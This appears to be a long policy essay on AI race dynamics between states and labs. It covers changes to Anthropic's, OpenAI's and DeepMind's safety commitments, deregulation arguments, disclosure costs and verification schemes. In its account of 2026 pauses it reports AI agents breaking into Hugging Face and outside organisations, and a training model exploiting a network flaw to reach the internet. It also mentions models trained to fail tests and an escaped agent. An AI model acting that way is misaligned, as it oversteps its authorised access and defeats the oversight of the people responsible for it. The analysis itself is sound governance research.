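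Katzke and Futerman think any non-negligible risk is enough reason for a state not to build superintelligence. This makes sense if states care only about survival, because a state that is already safe gains little from building it. It makes less sense for a government that expects superintelligence to cure diseases or make the country rich, because that government has more to gain.

Enmity affects which agreements the two sides could reach. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster. It therefore gains nothing from a deal that only makes the leader's project safer, but it would gain from a deal under which nobody builds. If the rivals regard each other's success as a catastrophe, a full moratorium might be easier to agree on than common safety standards, even though it is much more restrictive.

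In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman think each state can have enough reason to stop racing if it fears for itself and believes the other will stop too, even if its leaders don't put humanity before their country. The paper quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who went further than most governments would. When discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

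That belief is the hardest part. In Katzke and Futerman's earlier calculation, the United States builds because it thinks China is 20 per cent likely to do so, which is higher than its own 10 per cent risk of losing control. It would refrain if it put China's chance below 10 per cent. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence, the true figure may already be low. The threshold also rises with the danger, so a government that takes the danger more seriously needs less trust in its rival before it refrains. If racing raised the risk of losing control from 10 to 40 per cent, the United States would do better to refrain unless it thought China at least 40 per cent likely to build.

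A state can also try to change what its rival expects. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one side binds itself to hold back as long as the other does. If the promise is credible, the other side need not fear being the only one to hold back, and it can safely make the same promise. A public statement is a weak commitment because a government that breaks it loses only some of its reputation. A stronger one would penalize cheating more heavily or make it easy to detect.

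All of this depends on both governments believing in the danger at the same time. A leader who agreed with Amodei that the right choices can make the risks very small would see little reason to give up superintelligence permanently, and Chinese leaders may not believe in superintelligence at all. Intelligence Rising is the only one of these tests in which a disaster hit everyone, and no team in it that was ready to deploy chose to wait because of the shared danger. By that point, though, its rivals were often ready too, and the players who stopped successfully had done so earlier, before anyone was close to winning.

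## How commitments to caution have changed under competition

AI companies publish some of their standards of caution, so outsiders can see how those standards have changed. Developers can weaken a norm of caution by making their promises depend on what rivals do, or by taking precautions only after someone has proved a system dangerous. Politicians can weaken it by describing restraint as helping the enemy. All three have happened since 2023, though leading American companies also slowed some of their own work in the second half of 2026.

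### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for the precautions it had in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said that it was adopting the rules "unilaterally". Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development making a global catastrophe imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

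Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) kept the company's promise to pause but included an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would be adding little to a risk that already existed. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

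Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the company's general promise to delay development. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

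Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster is highest when the gap between the teams is small, so the promises lapse where they would matter most. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and the sentence remains in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. But Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, and a promise to consider pausing leaves the company free to decide against it.

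Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, and it followed that procedure. In 2023, though, it expected most revisions to be incremental, and the emergency that would have justified a substantial loosening had not occurred. Anthropic says that even the milder situation it gives as its reason for the change, in which it pauses while careless developers continue, "has not yet arisen".

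### Whether a lone pause would make things worse

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Whether the argument is right depends partly on where the danger comes from.

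Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 27 per cent, and it falls to 19 per cent if one of them pauses. The pause raises the total risk only if it leads the other two to take much larger risks, of nearly 15 per cent each. Now suppose that only the first powerful system matters, as in the Armstrong model, and that the three developers are equally likely to build it. If the careful developer has a 10 per cent risk of disaster and the others have 40 per cent each, the average risk is 30 per cent. It rises to 40 per cent if the careful developer drops out. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for a race with one winner than for dangers that every new system adds to, such as help with making weapons.

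The 2025 footnote relied on a different argument, that Anthropic would add little to the risk. This is true if the other developers are reckless enough. If two competitors each carry a 60 per cent risk, a third developer with a 10 per cent risk raises the total risk by less than two percentage points. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all lower their safeguards because of it, the total risk rises a lot. The 2023 footnote ruled out this reasoning expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom".

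A conditional promise to pause can also be better than an unconditional one, because a developer that pauses only if its competitors are careful gives them a reason to be careful. Katzke and Futerman recommend that states make roughly this kind of commitment. But Anthropic's version is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every competitor with such a model. If there were five, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about a third.

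### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. But OpenAI attaches more conditions than Anthropic did in its footnote. It has to confirm rigorously that such a release has occurred, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this.

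The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to just above 40. The rival could not then use a similar clause to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. The clause alone would not set off repeated rounds of cuts, but it could let the least careful developer determine the minimum for everyone else.

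Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

| Document | When a rival's conduct can lower the standard | What the company still promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | To consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
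| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | To announce the change and stay more protective than that developer |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer has passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or soon will | To acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and lacks strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful | To carry out its own safety plans and publish regular reports on risk |

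None of these clauses distinguishes American competitors from Chinese ones. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0: its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone. As an example of the third, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure for the change, an explanation thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong.

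Rivalry between states may affect these promises through American politics. Anthropic says that policymakers have shifted towards AI competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety has gained little support in Washington. If American officials avoid safety rules because they fear China, no American company can count on the law to hold its domestic competitors to the same standard. A promise to pause then becomes harder to keep, even if the company's managers are not concerned about China themselves.

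### Who has to prove what

Safety tests are often inconclusive, so a commitment to caution has to specify what the developer does when they are. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on the company. If testing could not show that a new model was safely below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model could therefore get stronger safeguards without proof that it was dangerous.

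Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the biological risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. If developers acted only on proof of danger, fast progress would help them avoid acting, because the proof would usually concern a model they had already replaced.

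A simple calculation supports putting the burden on the developer. Suppose safeguards cost c and would prevent a disaster that costs H. They are worth having if the probability of the disaster is greater than c/H. If the disaster would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, that threshold is 1 per cent. A developer that can only place the probability between 5 and 50 per cent therefore already knows enough to justify the safeguards.

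In version 3.0, Anthropic still wants developers to make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, but for the most capable systems this is mainly a recommendation to the industry. Its own two promises to delay depend on evidence about competitors, and neither applies if Anthropic doesn't know how close or how careful those competitors are. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows it to lower its safeguards only after confirming what a rival has done, so it has to keep them while it is unsure. Rivals who can't verify each other's standards will therefore be more careful under OpenAI's wording than under Anthropic's.

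Anthropic has also raised the level of capability at which its strictest rules apply. In May 2025, its rules required a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels for any model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By July 2026, a model counted as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress had dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably included automated research. Anthropic still wants to provide an argument about sabotage at a lower level of capability, and expects to be able to, but it no longer guarantees one.

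The company attributes these changes to the difficulty of defining and measuring the threshold. It also gave reasons other than competition for some earlier relaxations. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between regular full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, when it first activated its third level of safeguards, it dropped the requirement that those safeguards stop sophisticated insiders, saying the relevant dangers did not depend on such people. These may be good reasons, but a company approaching one of its own limits has a motive to relax it even without a rival, so a weaker rule is not always evidence of competition.

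OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says it now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

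### Restraint as help for the enemy

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that talk of an AI race has made avoiding regulation look like a patriotic duty. His examples come from politicians and companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which did not become law. Its supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without it. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

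The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, proposed asking businesses which federal rules hindered AI and then acting on their answers. Reviewing rules this way may overlook the harms they prevent. The plan also proposed considering a state's AI laws when deciding on federal funding. But it called for federal testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, and for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. The administration used the race as a reason to remove rules, while keeping some precautions that it thought served national security.

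By September 2026 the argument had become more personal. When company heads called for slower development, Trump responded that only China was happy about their warnings. He didn't address whether the warnings were true. China might well be pleased to see American companies slow down, and the systems might still be too dangerous to build quickly. The argument makes it awkward to warn of a danger, because a more convincing warning seems to help the enemy more.

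Abiri grants that national security is what matters and asks whether deregulation delivers it. The case for deregulation, as he reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

1. Safety rules slow developers down a lot.
2. The extra speed from removing them brings a lead that lasts.
3. That lead does more for national security than the rules would have done.
4. So a country should remove the rules.

Abiri thinks all three premises are false, though the argument fails if any one of them is. He disputes the first by saying that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The experience of AI companies gives his view mixed support. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but doubts it could do the same at higher levels. OpenAI says its new requirements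 slow its releases. Abiri may be right about the rules governments have mostly discussed so far but wrong about the precautions the most dangerous systems would need.

He rejects the third premise, arguing that deregulation makes the country less safe over every period he considers. In the near term, it leaves societies open to cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation. Later, it lets small groups learn how to make biological weapons, and eventually it leads countries to deploy systems they can't control. The argument about biological weapons is probably the strongest of these replies to people who worry about China. A Chinese government with its own advanced models gains little from lax American rules, but a terrorist group without such models could gain a lot.

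Abiri also argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit everything the companies did in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in two months. Axios reported that in August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

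The stated reason in each case was an incident or a bad test result. OpenAI's competitors had not fallen behind that summer, so its decisions are good evidence that bad news about a company's own systems can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks.

The halts set OpenAI back, though it is hard to know by how much. Eleven days is more than a fifth of the seven weeks that a record-holding model typically stays ahead, but only about 5 per cent of a seven-month lead over China. A short pause therefore matters much more in the competition between companies than in the rivalry between states, and the fear of losing to China is a poor reason to refuse one. A company that stops training can also release models it has already finished, as OpenAI did two days after the September incident.

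Some of the new precautions are permanent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies just over three months of progress for each doubling of computing power. At that rate, losing that much would set a developer back by about a month. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

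These measures protect OpenAI as well as the public. A company whose agents break into other people's systems may face lawsuits and lose customers, and few businesses would buy an agent that ignores the limits they set. OpenAI's own rules also required some of the restraint. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level needs stronger safeguards even during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, two weeks before the announcement.

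Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Its later steps, such as delaying a training run by at least six weeks, had a broader purpose, which Amodei set out in his essays on pacing. With other American laboratories so close, Anthropic probably lacked the clear lead that would have obliged it to delay under its own policy. It was more cautious in the autumn than it had promised to be in February. But competitors and governments can't plan around caution that Anthropic hasn't promised and could end without breaking any rule.

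Public statements are weaker evidence than halted training, because signing an open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't delay anything. The accord that Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September goes somewhat further, since it covers internal controls and outside auditors. It also applies to several competitors at once, so complying should put each of them at less of a disadvantage than acting alone would. But the accord is voluntary and no Chinese company signed it, so a signatory that falls behind could leave for the same reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause.

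## Why disclosing capabilities becomes costly

Outside auditors can check a company's promises only if the company shows them its systems, and what they see may reach a rival. A developer or government can lose in four ways when a rival learns what its systems can do.

### Four costs

A rival may copy what it learns from a disclosure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which made it much better at many tasks. Anyone who heard about this technique could use it the same day. Testers look for such techniques to find out the most a dangerous model can do, so a full report of a safety test may also explain how to improve a model.

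Disclosure may also expose weaknesses. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, but the company that publishes the report suffers the consequences and may show attackers where to look.

Evidence of a lead may make the rival cut its own testing short or, if it fears domination, sabotage the leader's project. (Seeing a rival's real progress can also calm a side that had imagined something worse.)

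A side's bargaining position weakens when others learn that it is behind. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 memorandum in which the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections, warning that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried that France, an ally, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

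A developer can reduce the risk of copying and protect its weak points by leaving out technical detail, but the other two risks remain. Even without technical detail, a side that discloses it is a year ahead can alarm its rival, and one that discloses it is a year behind can weaken its position in negotiations.

### How secrecy spreads to regulators, allies and the public

The simplest way to keep something from a rival is to tell almost nobody. If each office that receives a report has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent with 10 recipients and about 64 per cent with 50. A developer that wants to keep the chance below 10 per cent can tell at most five offices. It may leave out a regulator even if it trusts the regulator as much as anyone else.

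*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the American military keeps capabilities secret even from many of its own officials. The most secret projects are "special access programs", and very few officials know about all of them. Even in classified war games, many players are told only that a secret capability exists and are asked to trust that it will work. One American war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". The same could happen with AI, and a minister who doesn't know what a laboratory's best model can do can't make an informed decision about whether the laboratory should slow down.

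Allies have a similar problem. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, Austin Long says that if only some allies are allowed to know about a capability, they might have to do the planning and give the others finished plans. The White House reportedly asked that new models initially be withheld from Britain's AI Security Institute. This may be an example of the same problem, though the Americans may simply have wanted to test the models before anyone else.

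Rivalry between states is only part of the reason the public usually learns least. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that geopolitical competition has made disclosing a model's design, training data or weights a security problem. Tran also describes commercial motives that would remain if the rivalry ended. Open language models trail private ones by five to twelve months on standard tests, so a company that opens its own model may give up a valuable lead. The European Union's AI Act allows disclosure only where "strictly necessary", without defining the phrase, and Tran thinks companies can use claims of trade secrecy to block or delay access. A company protecting its profits can therefore cite competition with China, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive matters more.

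### When proof of compliance reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman begin with a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so both sides would gain from a deal to limit them. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why such deals are rare, because a state could prove its good behaviour by letting the other side inspect it. Their explanation is that inspectors also learn other things:

1. A state keeps to a limit only if the other side would be likely enough to catch it cheating.
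2. Monitoring therefore has to reach a certain minimum.
3. Monitoring also reveals military secrets that have nothing to do with the limit.
4. Beyond a certain maximum, the monitoring side learns so much that it would do better to attack or build more arms than to keep the deal.
5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

In their model, a state that cheats works secretly on new arms and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. Monitoring detects the work with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state can be induced to keep the deal if

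[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the deal creates for the two sides together, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the work either succeeds or comes to light. With S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring must detect cheating at least 44 per cent of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the minimum rises to 76 per cent. If inspections able to detect more than 60 per cent of cheating would reveal too much, the two sides could make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

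AI seems likely to resemble the second case, since a developer can make rapid progress out of sight. *Dual Use Deception* adds that monitoring has to be more intrusive when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that it exposes more when the technology is closely tied into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features, because the same model can serve a bank and an army.

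Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. He had good reason to worry about inspectors, since the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

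Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor its construction. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production, and checking for that would have required inspections that Britain and the United States didn't want.

The superpowers found a way round the problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so some of the secrecy that had seemed to come from the rivalry was protecting the generals.

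The theory fits these cases well, but governments had other reasons to refuse some of the deals, and the cases were chosen by Coe and Vaynman. They write that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the arming better monitoring could have prevented. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

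### What a state can afford to show

Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime competition, a state weighs the political benefit of showing a capability against the military benefit of hiding it. The choice depends mainly on whether the state has another way to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond.

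According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the flaws it exploited. But in 1983 the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This risked less because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

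The best-documented case is the US Navy's ability to track Soviet missile submarines, which it hid in the 1960s because it expected the Soviets to respond if they found out. A spy in the Navy, John Walker, told them, and they began to keep their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Navy had recovered some of the ability and discussed it openly in Congress, because it no longer thought the Soviets could build submarines quiet enough to avoid tracking. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

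A state can disclose part of a capability and hide the rest. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests revealing what a weapon can do while concealing the technical data. But Green and Long are mainly concerned with countermeasures, and an AI developer also has to worry about copying. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the spread of technology in an exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. In the table below, the second column covers copying and countermeasures, and the last applies Coe and Vaynman's question about proof.

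| What a developer could show | How fast a rival could copy or counter it | What Green and Long's argument suggests | What proof might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | At once, because they are the finished system | Hide the weights and show what the model can do | Everything, if inspectors can read the weights |
| Training methods | Perhaps in weeks or months | Hide them until others discover them | The training records, and so the methods |
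| Evaluation results | Slowly for an overall score, quickly for a particular trick or software flaw | Publish scores and hold back details | The test questions, or how to get the most out of the model |
| Computing capacity | Over years, because chips and power are scarce | Show it | Little from outside a data centre, but much more from inside |

Computing capacity is the AI asset most like a battleship. A country with many more chips than its rival might show them off, as the Navy showed off its submarine tracking, to persuade the rival that it can't catch up. The rival might instead conclude that it has to hurry. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway, so the country would gain little by trying to keep them secret.

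Showing what a model can do carries risks for its developer. Even if the developer sells access and keeps the weights, rivals can distil the model by training their own on its outputs. How much a developer gains by keeping evaluation results secret depends on what it wants. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, publishing the flaw lets everyone repair it and hurts only those who hoped to exploit it.

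### Why silence doesn't give the weak away

A standard argument in economics, called unravelling, suggests that this secrecy should collapse. Suppose five developers have strengths of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and outsiders know these numbers but not which developer has which. Outsiders assume that a silent developer is average, at 60, so the strongest gains by proving that it is at 100. The average of the remaining four is now 50, so the developer at 80 gains by disclosing too. The average then falls to 40, and the developer at 60 discloses. The developer at 40 does the same, and outsiders can infer that the only one still silent is at 20.

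This process can stop if disclosure also harms the developer. If every developer loses 25 points by disclosing, the two strongest still disclose, but the third stays silent because it would gain only 20. If the loss is instead half of a developer's strength, because a stronger developer has more for others to copy, nobody discloses, since even the strongest would lose 50 points to gain 40. Outsiders then can't tell from silence whether a developer is weak or strong.

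The argument also assumes that everyone wants to look strong. A leader that fears sabotage or a rival's crash programme may prefer to look average. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may hide its strength even if this leads to war, because its enemy would prepare for any strength it revealed.

Outsiders must also know that there is something to disclose. A laboratory may be silent about a dangerous ability because its model lacks the ability, because it has not tested for it, or because it has tested and is withholding an unwelcome result. The monitoring lag makes it harder to tell, since a rival may not yet know that the model exists.

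People do not always read a state's silence about its capabilities as weakness. American leaders read Iraq's silence as hidden strength and went to war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Britain refused inspections in the 1930s, but this did not single it out as weak, partly because the United States also objected to them.

Unravelling should work better between companies competing for customers. A company loses little by publishing a test score, and buyers will suspect a product that has none. Commercial competition may therefore lead companies to publish flattering scores while still keeping their methods and failures secret.

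Coe and Vaynman use a small part of the same reasoning when they assume that a state will already have revealed anything it benefits from revealing. In AI, this assumption may leave out an important benefit of monitoring. A careful developer, or a government that has stopped a project, may be unable to show this convincingly until someone builds a way to monitor it.

### The incentive to exaggerate

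Disclosure is worth less if people can't trust it. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while the better American ships looked dull because their missiles were inside the hull. The Soviet navy could impress foreign governments with ships that would probably have lost a battle.

Exaggeration can also make a rival waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken discusses revealing just enough about a capability to make competitors spend resources defending against something they only partly understand. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently fed the Soviets misleading details about stealth aircraft to make them believe in the technology without learning how to defeat it.

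An AI developer can exaggerate its model's abilities without lying. It can run many tests and publish the best results, or test the model on questions that were in its training data, which Bucknall and colleagues note can inflate scores. Investors and customers reward high scores. Under an agreement that limited dangerous abilities, a developer would instead want its model to do badly on tests of those abilities.

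False claims also make honest disclosure riskier. Suppose one developer in five has made a breakthrough and announces it, and a quarter of the others announce one falsely. Only half of the announcements are then true, so an honest developer has to reveal more to be believed, which gives rivals more to copy. A rival that believes a false announcement may also shorten its own testing to catch up.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

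The missile-factory sensor worked because it checked only one thing. Researchers hope to make checks on AI equally narrow. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish discovering new facts about a system from verifying a claim its owner has already made. Discovering which data a developer trained on would expose a lot, but confirming that it used a particular dataset need not.

A check on how a developer uses its chips could work like this:

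1. Each side lists its large data centres and AI chips. The other compares the list with sales records and spot checks of shipments.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model. A device that both sides trust records a fingerprint of each copy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy but doesn't reveal what is in it.
3. The developer hands over the fingerprints and an account of what its chips were doing, but no weights, data or code.
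4. Inspectors pick some stretches of the work at random. The developer reruns them on a sealed computer that both sides have examined.
5. The computer reports only whether the results match the fingerprints and how much computing the work took.

If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, rerunning 60 stretches would catch the developer about 95 per cent of the time. The method is weaker against a developer that does its forbidden work on unlisted chips. Reruns can also produce slightly different numbers on different machines, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat could try to exploit.

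An evaluation result needs a different procedure:

1. The two sides agree on the kind of test, the program that scores it and what the final report will contain.
2. The developer loads its encrypted model into a sealed computer, and the rival loads its encrypted questions. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
3. The computer runs the test and produces a signed statement with the score and the model's fingerprint.
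4. It erases the model and the questions, so that only the statement leaves.
5. Inspectors later check that the model in use has the same fingerprint.

Instead of trusting the computer, the rival could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a hidden model gave certain answers. Producing this proof takes far more computing than running the model.

Neither version shows that the test brought out everything the model can do. The developer could train the model to fail certain questions, or the rival could ask them badly. Making sure that a model is performing as well as it can requires the techniques that developers least want to share.

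By 2026, developers and governments had some parts of this procedure. Nvidia sells AI chips with a sealed mode that protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. Protecting the data from a government that owns the building and can take the chip apart is harder. A network of government AI safety institutes has used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which are shared software for running tests, in a trial. Bucknall and colleagues reported early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private, but in April 2025 they called methods for verifying chip use "nascent" and said these would probably have to withstand physical tampering. Nobody has publicly shown the whole procedure working between hostile governments.

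If the two sides built the missing tools together, each would have more reason to trust them, but each could also plant a hidden flaw that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

A third party could instead inspect the secrets and report only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason not to. Tran sees a role for countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and ties to both powers. Their inspectors would be obvious targets for both powers' spies.

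Even a perfect check of a model's capabilities can reveal which side is ahead. A verified score is more alarming than a rumour if it shows that the other side is far ahead. The two sides can reduce this problem by having the check report only whether a model is below an agreed limit. If both developers pass, neither learns whose model is stronger.

### Safety topics that rivals can share

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without revealing secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both sides wanted to avoid an unauthorised explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both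 better behaved and more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of safety research by asking whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge research on verification and shared protocols to be less difficult than shared infrastructure and evaluations, but each area contains safer and riskier topics:

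| Area | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm facts that both sides already know | Details of each side's chips and data-centre security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, general standards for protecting weights | Detailed practices for national security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A shared computing cluster, which either side could misuse |
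| Evaluations | Tests for bias and false statements | Tests of hacking ability, techniques for getting the most out of a model |

These are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate how useful cooperation in each area would be. The safest topics may also be less useful. Protocols carry little risk partly because they record what both sides already know, while tests of hacking ability concern one of the dangers governments fear most. A common definition of an incident could still be valuable, because the planned US–China incident channel needs one.

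Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position. Most American papers in the field, however, have no foreign co-author. Wagner and Simon (2026) propose sorting fields of US–China research into green, yellow and red according to their security risk. AI would have to be sorted by individual topic, because a field rated green could include a technique that should be rated red.

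Zhang and Du favour narrow cooperation to contain cyberattacks by AI agents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. They argue that the United States could do this without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. If an American agent escaped, a warning listing the accounts and addresses it was using would help Chinese engineers block it without revealing how the agent was trained.

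## Whether rivals who can see each other's progress race less

Better verification would let two rivals see each other's progress without revealing their methods. Researchers have built several mathematical models of what rivals would do with that knowledge, with conflicting results on whether it would make them more careful.

### What the teams know before they choose

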